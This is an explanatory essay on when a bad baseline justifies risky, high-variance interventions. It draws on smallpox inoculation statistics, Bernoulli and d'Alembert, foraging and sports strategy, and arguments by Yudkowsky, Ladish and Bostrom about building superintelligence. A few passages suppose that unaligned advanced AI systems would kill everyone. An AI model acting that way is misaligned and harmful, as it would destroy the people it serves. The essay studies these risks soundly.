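# When a bad status quo justifies high-variance technology interventions

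## What is the argument for a risky intervention when things are already bad?

A high-variance intervention is an action whose possible outcomes range from much better to much worse than what would happen without it. Examples include reflecting sunlight back into space to cool the planet, releasing mosquitoes with a self-spreading gene to try to end malaria, and building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which some philosophers liken to dangerous surgery on a dying patient. Defenders of such projects argue that if the consequences of doing nothing are bad enough, the gamble may be the better choice, even though nobody can confidently predict how it would turn out.

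The argument has three premises:

1. Without the intervention, events will take a course that has serious dangers of its own.
2. The intervention could turn out much better than that course or much worse, and nobody can say with confidence which.
3. Compared with that course, dangers included, the intervention offers better prospects.

The argument's defenders conclude that people who can make the intervention have good reason to do so. Strictly, they also need to show that no third option, such as a safer version or a delay, is better than both intervening and doing nothing. Delay can have option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, but the case for it weakens the worse things get during the wait.

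"Status quo" is a slightly misleading name for the course of events without the intervention, since it suggests the present standing still. Here it means what would happen over time, including any decline or danger already under way, and "baseline" means the same. A healthy child in Boston in the early spring of 1721 had nothing wrong with her. Her baseline was bad all the same, because smallpox was about to arrive by ship. The yearly probability of death or catastrophe along the baseline is the background hazard. The transition risk is the one-off probability of catastrophe from making the intervention. People run the background hazard again every year and the transition risk only once, so over a long enough period a modest hazard can outweigh a frightening operation. (Only the part of the hazard that the intervention would remove counts in its favour, however. A cure for one of a patient's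 two fatal diseases leaves her with the other.)

The argument from a bad status quo requires only that a risky option do better on average, not that risk be good in itself. Suppose a patient has exactly two years to live, and a surgeon offers an operation that kills half of all patients immediately and gives the rest ten years. The expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is five years. If the operation instead gave survivors only four years, the average would be two years, the same as without surgery. An economist would call this second operation a mean-preserving spread, because it widens the range of outcomes without changing their average. The patient could reasonably want the first operation and see no benefit in the second, so anyone who recommends a wider spread for its own sake needs a further reason.

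The operation is worth the risk for this patient because she has only two years to live without it. If she had eight, the same operation, with the same chance of giving her ten years, would mean an expected loss of three years instead of an expected gain of three.

Many of the disputed interventions are also poorly understood, which can mean several things. People may not know how an intervention works, they may have no record of its use, or its effects may appear so late that early results reveal little. An intervention can have one of these problems without the others. A remedy that works for unknown reasons but that thousands of people have taken is a much safer bet than one that has an elegant theory but has never been given to patients.

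### Smallpox inoculation

People were making this argument about smallpox inoculation, with numbers, three hundred years ago. An inoculator put matter from a smallpox pustule into the skin of a healthy person, who normally had a mild case and was then immune for life, but sometimes died. Vaccination, which used the much safer cowpox, arrived only at the end of the eighteenth century.

Nobody in the 1720s knew that a virus caused smallpox. Physicians who tried to explain inoculation mostly relied on humoral pathology, the ancient doctrine that illness comes from disorder in the body's fluids (Eriksen 2013, *Cure or Protection?*). But they did have a record of its use. Cotton Mather, a Boston minister, had learned of the practice from enslaved Africans and from two accounts by doctors in Turkey, according to the history site Mass Moments. Inoculation also showed its main effects within weeks.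 Because only its mechanism was poorly understood, it is a limited precedent for technologies that also lack a record of use and quick results.

When smallpox came ashore in Boston in 1721, the town tried to isolate the infected sailors and failed. Mather pressed the local doctors to inoculate, and all but one ignored him. The exception was the surgeon Zabdiel Boylston, who kept careful counts, and the James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reproduces them:

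| Boston, 1721 | Died | Survived | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox | 844 | 4,915 | 14.7% |
| Inoculated smallpox | 6 | 276 | 2.1% |

Natural smallpox was about seven times as deadly as inoculation. (Research History, another historical site, gives 5,889 natural cases with the same 844 deaths, which hardly changes the rate, and reports that smallpox caused more than three-quarters of all deaths in the town that year.) James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, collected reports from England and found similar rates, with 2,848 deaths in 22,151 natural cases and 13 in 624 inoculations.

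Opponents said that the comparison was unfair because inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health. That is a good objection, and Boylston may have been answering it when he described his patients as "of all ages and constitution" in the title of his book. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only six deaths. Still, the James Lind Library puts the plausible range for the Boston ratio at roughly 3 to 15, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Selection could explain the whole gap only if Boylston's patients were a seventh as likely as their neighbours to die of naturally acquired smallpox.

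The two death rates are not directly comparable, because the 14.7 per cent applies to people who had already caught smallpox and the 2.1 per cent applies to everyone Boylston inoculated. For someone who might never catch smallpox, the risk of dying from it without inoculation is 14.7 per cent multiplied by the chance of catching it. On the Boston figures, inoculation therefore lowers the risk of death for anyone whose chance of ever catching smallpox is above about one in seven. Advocates of inoculation exaggerated somewhat when they insisted that hardly anybody escaped the disease. Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, estimate from eighteenth-century data that about two newborns in three would eventually catch it, still far above one in seven, and that the others would die of something else first.

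### Bernoulli's calculation

Parents deciding whether to inoculate an infant against smallpox needed a comparison that covered a longer period than one epidemic. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician with a medical degree, attempted one in a memoir that colleagues read to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in spring 1760. Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, is an English text of the memoir with a commentary by the mathematical modeller Sally Blower.

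Bernoulli assumed that a person who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 8 chance of catching it each year, whatever their age, and that it kills 1 in 8 of those who catch it. He also assumed that nobody catches it twice, and that people who escape it die of other causes at the same rate as everybody else. For total mortality he used the astronomer Edmund Halley's life table for the city of Breslau, starting from 1,300 newborns.

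On these assumptions, smallpox each year kills one sixty-fourth of the people who have not yet had it. Bernoulli subtracted those deaths from Halley's totals, which left the deaths from everything else, and then applied the remaining death rates to an imaginary generation free from smallpox. At age *x* the two generations stand in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{survivors without smallpox}}{\text{survivors with smallpox}}=\frac{8e^{x/8}}{7e^{x/8}+1}$$

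This ratio equals 1 at birth and approaches 8/7 with age without reaching it. The limit is 8/7 because, if everyone lived long enough to catch smallpox, seven would survive it for every eight who would have lived without it.

He then put in a charge for the operation. If inoculation at birth kills 1 child in *N*, every later number in the smallpox-free column shrinks by that fraction. He gave results for several cases (the 641 below applies his rule to a figure he did not print):

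| State of a generation of 1,300 newborns | Life expectancy at birth | Alive at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural smallpox, no inoculation | 26 years 7 months | 565 |
| No smallpox, inoculation harmless | 29 years 9 months | 644 |
| No smallpox, inoculation kills 1 in 200 | 29 years 7 months | 641 |
| No smallpox, inoculation kills 100 in 943 | 26 years 7 months | 576 |

The bottom row is the break-even point. The generation lives a combined 38,706 years without smallpox and 34,605 with it, so the gain falls to zero when inoculation kills a fraction 1 − 34,605/38,706, or about 10.6 per cent. This is lower than the disease's own fatality rate of 1 in 8 because children who die of inoculation die in infancy and lose more years of life than those who die of natural smallpox, usually a few years later.

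Bernoulli thought 1 in 200 a pessimistic figure for the operation. Put as a comparison of hazards, the case is lopsided. A child who has not had smallpox runs a background hazard from it of 1 in 64 each year, and the transition risk of 1 in 200 equals about four months of that. Even the Boston death rate of 2.1 per cent, from almost forty years earlier, would have left a gain of about two and a half years of life, if it held for newborns. (Bernoulli admitted that it might not: infants in the cradle could be more vulnerable.)

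Bernoulli's constant rate of 1 in 8 is certainly wrong. Dietz and Heesterbeek show from deaths recorded in The Hague that the risk of infection peaked at around age seven, and from records in Verona that the disease was deadliest for the very young and for older adults. Bernoulli knew that his rates were rough and lacked the data to improve them. But the break-even risk is about twenty times the risk he attributed to inoculation, so an error in his inputs would have to be enormous to reverse his conclusion in favor of inoculation.

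In a shorter piece for the Academy's public session that April, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, Bernoulli put even more emphasis on comparing inoculation with the deaths that already occur. Of 20,000 four-year-olds, about 60 die in any given month, so if 20,000 children of that age are inoculated and 60 die in the following month, those deaths do not show that the operation killed anyone. He also imagined that all mortality came from fourteen diseases, each with its own inoculation, and that each inoculation killed 1 patient in 100, which he took to be three or four times the real danger. Someone who underwent all fourteen would survive with probability (99/100)¹⁴, about 87 per cent. Bernoulli argued that this should not horrify anyone, because 13 deaths in 100 is about half of what disease already causes in the first year of life alone, and the survivors would then live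 free of illness into old age.

### D'Alembert's objections

Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, mathematician and co-editor of the *Encyclopédie*, attacked the memoir before the same Academy in November 1760. He and Bernoulli agreed that inoculation benefited the public, as a teaching text from the Université de Bordeaux notes, but he denied that Bernoulli's calculations showed what an individual should do.

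D'Alembert's main complaint about the ordinary calculation of inoculation's value was about time. In *On the Duration of Life*, he lets *a* stand for the years a person can expect to live, *c* for the years inoculation adds, and 1/*n* for the risk that it kills. The ordinary calculation sets a loss of *a*/*n* against a gain of *c*. But the patient runs the risk this month, while the extra years are distant and come when old age spoils them. He thought the loss should therefore weigh more and the gain less, and he admitted that he knew no rule for how much.

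He backed this up with an imaginary lottery in which half of those who enter die at once and the other half live to be a hundred. The expected lifespan is fifty years, well above what people of his day could look forward to, yet it is hard to imagine anyone buying a ticket. In *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities*, D'Alembert made the same point about money. An even chance of 1,000 écus has the same expected value as a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million, but he thought anyone should prefer the even chance.

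The lottery is a serious objection to the idea that a higher expected value is enough to make a gamble worth taking, because it satisfies all three premises if "better prospects" means only a better average. It is a much weaker objection to inoculation itself. With Bernoulli's figures, *a*/*n* is about a month and a half and *c* is about thirty-eight months, so a parent would have to value a month lost now more than twenty months gained later to decide against inoculation.

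Nearly all the benefit of inoculation goes to the hundred or so children in every 1,300 whom smallpox would have killed, and each of them gains about forty years, starting in childhood. D'Alembert was therefore also wrong to treat the gain as three extra years at the end of life. Half of the smallpox deaths in Bernoulli's table happen before the age of four and a half. If inoculation kills 1 in 200, the inoculated generation has more survivors by its first birthday, 1,012 to 1,000, and at every age after that. Someone could prefer those odds without liking risk or caring about averages. D'Alembert's objection is stronger for an adult of thirty who had so far escaped the disease, and Bernoulli conceded that such people might need separate calculations.

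D'Alembert also had a moral point. In *Risk and the Masses*, Fressoz (2010) reports his remark that losing a son to natural smallpox is different from losing him to an inoculation one has ordered. One can reply that a father who declines has also chosen a risk for his son, and a larger one. That is right about the child's interests, but people still disagree about whether it settles what the father is responsible for, and comparing the risks will not resolve that disagreement. French parents seem to have sided with d'Alembert. By Fressoz's account, the list of people inoculated in France had fewer than a hundred names after four years of campaigning, and little more than a thousand ten years later.

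Another question is whose interest the calculation serves. Bernoulli wrote openly from the side of the State. He estimated that without smallpox, 25,000 more people in France would reach sixteen every year, and he remarked that a ruler could ignore the small deduction for deaths from inoculation. D'Alembert objected that a mother would not ignore it. According to Tröhler (2020), in *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies*, Bernoulli responded that a citizen should choose what calculation shows to be rational, and he attributed d'Alembert's criticism partly to jealousy.

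Bernoulli had the better argument on the main question. If every newborn faces the same odds, the generation's average lifespan is also each child's life expectancy, so whatever improves one improves the other. Society's interest and the child's diverge near the break-even point, where inoculation would add nothing to the average lifespan. Bernoulli argued that it would still benefit society, because 576 people would be alive at twenty-five instead of 565, and the additional deaths would all be among small children, who were in his words "useless to the State". In a starker example, he asked whether it is better for the State that 1,000 children all die at twenty or that 500 die in the cradle and 500 live to forty, with 20,000 years of life in total either way.

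Bernoulli chose the option with deaths in infancy, which is a mean-preserving spread. He favored the spread itself, because his State gets nothing from infants and a great deal from adults. D'Alembert considered nearly the same pair of options from the position of someone who has to live through one of them. He compared an assured fifty years of life with an even chance of dying within the hour or living a hundred years, and refused to call them equal. Neither man made an arithmetic mistake. Bernoulli was choosing for the State and d'Alembert for an individual, and a wide spread that benefits a treasury can be terrible for a person.

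### Risk to other people

People inoculated with smallpox could infect others. According to the Harvard site Science in the News, the Boston physician William Douglass feared that inoculation would only spread the epidemic through the town faster. This was probably the most serious objection to inoculation, because the gamble could also harm people other than the person who took it. For Fressoz, the moral problem concerns the neighbours and passers-by who had not chosen the risk, and the children who were too young to choose. Fressoz (2025) reports in *Variole retour sur 2 siècles d'inoculation et de vaccination* that several French *parlements* (regional high courts) banned inoculation in towns for this reason in the 1760s.

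Bernoulli had an answer to the fear that inoculation would spread smallpox, which Blower reconstructs in her commentary. He supposed that universal inoculation would produce 13 artificial cases for every 8 natural ones at the time, but that an artificial case was 13 times milder and spread a quarter as easily. Natural smallpox would then be 32 times as dangerous as smallpox from the inoculated. The factors of 13 and 4 rest on little more than the observation that inoculated patients had fewer pustules. His answer also works only if everyone is inoculated. A few inoculations in a town with no smallpox at the time could start an outbreak, so the neighbours had to compare that risk with a season without the disease.

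Dietz and Heesterbeek calculate that smallpox can no longer maintain itself in a population once about 80 per cent of people are immune. A family could then do best by skipping inoculation and letting everyone else take the risk. The interests of the individual and the State would then conflict in a way that neither Bernoulli nor d'Alembert had in mind.

### Why this gamble was easy to judge

Apart from the danger of contagion, each inoculation risked only one person's life. Boylston's figures cover 282 people, and he learned something from each case before operating on the next. In London, experimenters tried the method on seven Newgate prisoners before the Princess of Wales had her children inoculated. If the operation had proved deadly, its promoters could have stopped after a handful of deaths.

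Results also came quickly. Bernoulli allowed a month for the induced illness, after which the patient was either dead or recovering. Practitioners could count and compare results and change their methods, and they appear to have improved. Jurin put the risk of death at about 1 in 50 in the 1720s, and Charles Marie de La Condamine, the leading French campaigner for inoculation, put it at 1 in 300 in 1754. The campaigners produced many of these figures themselves, as their critics noticed, but anybody in Boston or Paris could go and look at the patients.

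Finally, Boston could have survived being wrong about inoculation. If all 282 of Boylston's patients had died, the toll would still have been smaller than that of natural smallpox in October 1721 alone, when the disease killed 411 people there. The town would have gone on without inoculation. A harm is unrecoverable if nobody can regain the earlier position or the chance to try again afterward. The deaths would have been unrecoverable for the patients but not for Boston as a whole.

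## When does a wider spread of outcomes help in itself?

Without surgery, the patient had two years to live. Surgery gave her an even chance of dying at once or living four years, which is also two years on average. Suppose a cure for her disease will reach the hospital in three years. Without surgery she will die before it arrives, and with surgery she has an even chance of living to receive it. Surgery is now clearly the better choice because of its wider spread of outcomes.

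A mean-preserving spread, which widens the range of outcomes without changing their mean, raises average value when each extra unit of the outcome is worth more than the one before. A gain then adds more value than an equal loss removes, and a graph of value against outcome is convex, meaning it bends upward. When each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the graph is concave, or bends downward, and the same spread lowers average value. When every unit is worth the same, the graph is a straight line and the spread leaves average value unchanged.

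This result is known as Jensen's inequality, and a small example is enough to show it. A bird can have four seeds for certain or an even chance of one seed or seven, which is also four on average:

| Value of *x* seeds | Shape of the curve | Four seeds for certain | One or seven, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*² | Convex | 16 | 25 |
| *x* | Linear | 4 | 4 |
| √*x* | Concave | 2 | 1.8 |

Most everyday value curves are concave, because people use the first of anything they get for what they need most. This is why they buy insurance, which narrows the spread of outcomes but costs them money on average. Bernoulli's State was an exception. Its value curve for the length of a life was convex, so it gained from the wider spread.

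### When only a threshold matters

For the patient waiting for a cure, value rises in a single step. Every lifespan under three years is equally useless to her, and every lifespan over three years gets her the cure. Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the usual measure of spread, and that success means getting above a threshold *T*. The chance of success is then

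$$P(\text{success})=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 has opposite effects on the two sides of the threshold:

| Position of the mean | Chance of success, *σ* = 1 | Chance of success, *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units below the threshold | 2.3% | 15.9% |
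| At the threshold | 50% | 50% |
| 2 units above the threshold | 97.7% | 84.1% |

More spread improves the odds for someone who expects to fall short and worsens them for someone who expects to succeed. Widening the distribution further moves every chance in the table towards 50 per cent but never past it, so someone who expects to fall short has to raise the mean to get better than even odds.

In this formula, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of the gap to the standard deviation. If the standard deviation doubles, the gap can also double without changing that chance. A person 2 units short could therefore accept a gamble that leaves her 4 units short on average, provided that it at least doubles the standard deviation.

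### Hungry animals

A small bird in winter cannot feed at night, so by dusk it needs enough stored energy to last until morning. In 1981 the ecologist David Stephens worked out which of two food sources the bird should choose if both give the same amount on average but one varies more. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) sets out his answer, which biologists call the energy-budget rule. The bird should choose the variable source if its present reserves plus its expected gain for the day are less than it needs, and the steady source if they are more. This is the threshold calculation, with starvation as the result of falling short.

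*Risky Theories* (Kacelnik and Bateson, 1996) describes a 1990 experiment in which Thomas Caraco and his colleagues tested the rule on yellow-eyed juncos, which are small American songbirds. One feeding station gave a junco four millet seeds on every visit, and the other gave one or seven with equal probability. The experimenters kept the food the same and varied the temperature, because a bird burns more energy in the cold and the same seeds no longer meet its needs. The juncos preferred the steady station at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C.

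Using temperature fixed a flaw in earlier experiments, which had kept a bird's intake steady by making it wait longer after a large reward. The variable station therefore also had variable delays. Kacelnik and Bateson found that animals preferred variable delays in every study of them, whatever their energy budget, so the delays could have caused the preference for the variable station.

Some later work agrees with the junco result. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) trained Indian rock lizards to associate one colour of dish with two mealworms and another with either none or four. They fed 24 of the lizards every day and gave the other 22 no food for 48 hours between test days. Over 28 trials, the lizards that ate daily chose the steady dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times, while the hungry ones chose the steady dish 7.5 times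 and the variable dish 10 times. In the remaining trials they chose neither. The preference reversed, but it was modest in both groups, at about four choices to three. The two groups ate similar amounts and changed similarly in weight, so it is hard to know whether the hungry lizards were ever close to starving.

Most of the evidence is less favourable. Houston and Rosenström cite a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats avoided risk when food was easy to reach and became indifferent to it, but did not seek it, when food was harder to reach. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, hunger and thirst made mice avoid risk more. These results count against the rule as a description of how animals behave, but they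 don't affect the arithmetic, which concerns what would keep an animal alive if it knew the odds.

Under the rule, whether risk is worthwhile depends on where the bird can expect to be at dusk. Houston and Rosenström point out that being in a bad state is not enough, though people who apply the rule to human desperation often assume it is. A very hungry bird with hours of good feeding ahead of it should still choose the steady source. A bird so depleted that even a run of sevens would leave it short has nothing to gain from either station. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* mentions a reformulation of the rule along these lines, in which indifference to risk returns when the energy budget is very low or very high.

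According to Houston and Rosenström's review, a constant background danger from predators and disease makes no difference to which food source a bird should choose if starvation is the only thing it can affect. But if the bird also needs to build up enough energy to breed, the same danger can make the variable source better, even when the bird is gaining energy on average, because a bird that relies on slow gains may die before it breeds.

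### Teams that are losing

Sport has the clearest thresholds, because a defeat by one point usually counts the same as a defeat by thirty. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) describes a team that can take ten shots worth two points each or ten worth three, and that scores 12 points on average either way. The figures imply that it makes 60 per cent of its twos and 40 per cent of its threes. If the team needs 18 points to win, its chance is 4.6 per cent with twos and 16.6 per cent with threes. If it needs only 8, its chance is 94.5 per cent with twos and 83.3 per cent with threes.

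Raising variance usually means accepting a lower average. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out how much of its average score a losing basketball team should give up for more variance. His rule is to divide each strategy's expected final margin by the standard deviation of that margin and choose the strategy with the highest result. In one example, a team makes half of its twos but only 30 per cent of its threes, so switching to threes lowers its average score by a tenth and raises the variance by about 90 per cent. Against an opponent who makes 55 per cent of its twos, the team should switch once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or 8 points with twenty possessions to go. If it trails by 12 at that stage, switching raises its chance of winning only slightly, from 1.3 to 1.8 per cent by the formula.

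The benefit can be much larger when little time remains. Skinner also considers an American football team choosing among three types of play: a run that gains 3 yards nine times in ten, a short pass that gains 10 yards a quarter of the time, and a "Hail Mary", a long pass that gains 50 yards one time in fifty. The Hail Mary has by far the lowest average gain, at 1 yard per attempt against 2.7 for the run. But suppose the team needs 50 yards in five plays. Five runs gain at most 15 yards, and five short passes are enough only if all of them succeed, which has about a one in a thousand chance. If the team throws five Hail Marys, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10 per cent.

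Over a long game, a team's average matters more than its spread, because the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of plays and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Skinner therefore concludes that a team with very many plays left should maximise its average, which makes throwing Hail Marys in the first quarter a mistake.

### "Death with Dignity" and playing to outs

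On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced in a post, only partly as a joke, that the institute had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity would not solve AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people actually want, and that such systems would therefore kill everyone. He wrote that even doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%", so people needed some other way to stay motivated.

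He proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that each doubling of the odds earns one "dignity point", however low they start. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent earns about one point, and so does raising it from one in a million to two in a million.

Despite his pessimism, Yudkowsky argued against desperate gambles. He thought that people who feel doomed tend to assume that some convenient long shot will work, because otherwise everyone is dead anyway, and that they rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has only a 1 in 125 chance of being real. Yudkowsky also thought that such schemes usually do harm and take resources away from more realistic work.

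In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the slogan, which reminded him of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is an unlikely event that would still let a losing player win, and a player who "plays to her outs" plans for that event instead of trying to lose by less. If she will lose next turn unless she draws one of two cards from a deck of thirty, she has a 1 in 15 chance. Any plan that ignores those two cards is certain to fail, so she should plan as if she will draw one of them.

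The phrase could easily encourage the wishful thinking that Yudkowsky warned about. Ladish answered that a player has to find a real out before she can play to it, and until then she should look for one. He also distinguished comfortable assumptions from what must go right for humanity to survive. If survival depends on both a technical breakthrough and an international agreement, a researcher can reasonably work on the breakthrough even if she thinks the agreement is unlikely, because her work matters only if the agreement happens. The distinction is sound, but it justifies only work that does no damage if the agreement fails.

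In the discussion below *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader objected that people in real life, unlike a Magic player, don't know what their outs are. A plan that looks like an out may not be one, and there may be many others nobody has noticed. Someone who takes a drastic step because it seems like the only hope could destroy several of them. The position may also be less desperate than it looks, in which case ordinary careful play would have been better.

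The threshold table roughly shows how much this last possibility matters. Doubling the spread raises the chance of success by 13.6 percentage points for someone 2 units below the threshold and lowers it by the same amount for someone 2 units above. Someone who could be in either position should therefore make the change only if she thinks she is probably below the threshold.

Ladish anticipated the worry that his advice would encourage crazy or violent acts. He replied that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", and that playing to one's outs does not justify carrying out bad plans. A reader answered in the thread that it is much easier to do enormous damage than to solve the problem, so a few people who misunderstand the advice could outweigh many who apply it well. Ladish called this a legitimate concern but said that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry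 them out badly. He gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. That attack fell far short of what the sect wanted, but it still killed more than a dozen people. Ladish is probably right that most reckless plans fail, but the harm done by failed plans should be counted too.

### What the case for more spread assumes

A wider spread of outcomes helps in itself only if success is nearly all-or-nothing. Few problems that people hope to solve with technology are like that. Reducing warming by half a degree is better than not reducing it at all, and preventing half of all malaria deaths is worth a great deal. If each further degree of warming does more damage than the last, the value curve for the climate is concave, and extra spread makes things worse. A risky intervention against either problem therefore needs a better average outcome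 to justify it. Human extinction comes closer to a threshold, although philosophers disagree about whether the futures in which humanity survives are all roughly equally valuable.

The extra spread also must not lower the mean too much. A basketball coach can estimate the drop because she knows how often her players make each shot. With a poorly understood technology, nobody knows how far the mean will fall, and there is reason to expect a large drop. Yudkowsky argued that when engineers have misunderstood something fundamental about a rocket, it generally explodes rather than flying twice as far on the same fuel. A complicated thing has many more ways to fail than to exceed its designers' hopes, so ignorance about an intervention usually lowers the mean as well as widening the spread.

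Finally, a bad result must be little worse than what would happen without the gamble. The losing team can ignore the downside because a heavy defeat counts the same as a narrow one. People often wrongly believe they are in that position, and a leader about to lose power may have nothing left to lose even though the country could still lose a great deal.

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. A future in which enormous numbers of people, or other beings capable of suffering, live in lasting misery could be worse. In the case where the mean is 2 units below the threshold for survival, suppose that any outcome more than 5 units below the threshold is worse than extinction. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 still raises the chance of survival from 2.3 to 15.9 per cent, but it also raises the chance of an outcome worse than extinction from about 0.1 to 6.7 per cent. The first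 increase is about twice the second, so the wider spread does more harm than good if such an outcome is more than about twice as bad, compared with extinction, as survival is good.

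## How much risk is worth taking if everyone alive will otherwise die?

About 170,000 people die every day, and on present trends almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats those deaths as the baseline for judging superintelligence. He asks how large a chance of killing everyone people should accept if a successful superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

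Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, she can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. Surgery carries a much higher chance of death that day but, if it works, gives her many years in better health. Opponents of building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play is safe. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

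That answer is right about each person but not about humanity, because people who die of old age leave younger people behind, while a failed launch might leave nobody. Bostrom deliberately sets this difference aside by adopting a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might come to exist, for later work.

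### Life expectancy with and without a launch

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. A person who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately and *P* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

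$$(1-P)\times 1400>40,\quad\text{so}\quad P<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%$$

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching when

$$P<1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

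*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these break-even risks:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row assumes that superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing is too hard to reverse. Even then, the break-even chance of universal death is one in three.

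These figures are high because the potential gain in life expectancy is so large, and they don't measure how dangerous superintelligence would be. Bernoulli's break-even risk for inoculation was only 10.6 per cent because eliminating smallpox added about three years to a life expectancy of 26. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents that kill young adults. But the model assumes that every survivor gets the full benefit at once, which no medical advance has achieved.

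The exact length of the longer life hardly affects the break-even risk, which would still be 94 per cent if that life lasted 700 years instead of 1,400. How much people value years in the distant future affects it far more.

### What are the extra centuries worth?

The 97 per cent figure is based on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, the rate Bostrom uses most, the 40 years without superintelligence are worth about 18 years of life now and the 1,400 years with it only about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

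He then adds two further adjustments. One makes life after a successful launch twice as good as life now. The other gives life-years diminishing returns, so that their value curve is concave. For this he raises a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from studies of how people trade off length of life. Bostrom mostly reports how long to wait, but his formulas also imply these break-even risks for a choice between now and never:

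| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 61% |

Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. D'Alembert made much the same point with his lottery. With an exponent of 0.74, a person would take the coin flip only if winning multiplied her remaining years by more than about two and a half. This is mild risk aversion. Because the function has no ceiling, a large enough number of years can justify almost any gamble.

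The answer changes if value does have a ceiling. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Each further year makes people richer, but as they get richer, extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. According to Bostrom's summary of the model, the best stopping time depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption diminishes.

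A simpler gamble with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a launch either kills everyone or makes everyone permanently richer, without lengthening anyone's life. Measure consumption *c* in multiples of today's level, and suppose that a year of life today is worth five times what a person consumes in it. A standard utility function is then

$$u(c)=5+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}$$

where *γ* (gamma) sets how sharply the curve bends. At *γ* = 1 the formula becomes 5 + ln *c*. The largest acceptable risk is:

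| Curvature | Everyone 100 times richer | Everyone richer without limit |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 48% | approaches 100% |
| *γ* = 2 | 17% | 17% |
| *γ* = 3 | 9% | 9% |

At *γ* = 2, wealth can raise the value of a year from 5 to at most 6, so it cannot justify a risk above one in six, while at *γ* = 1 there is no such limit. Both values are common in economics, and data on how people behave at ordinary incomes cannot show how much they would value a hundredfold increase.

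Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner may refuse to develop transformative AI unless the risk of extinction can be eliminated. This conclusion reverses only if utility has no upper bound, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer.

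These economists appear to disagree sharply with Bostrom, but they are mostly valuing a different benefit. An extra year of life adds a whole new year's worth of utility, while extra wealth only improves years that people would have had anyway. Jones, too, finds that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers mortality. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on superintelligence making people live much longer. Making them rich would not be enough. (Growiec and Prettner's planner also counts the future utility that extinction would destroy, which is a further reason for caution.)

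### How long is it worth waiting?

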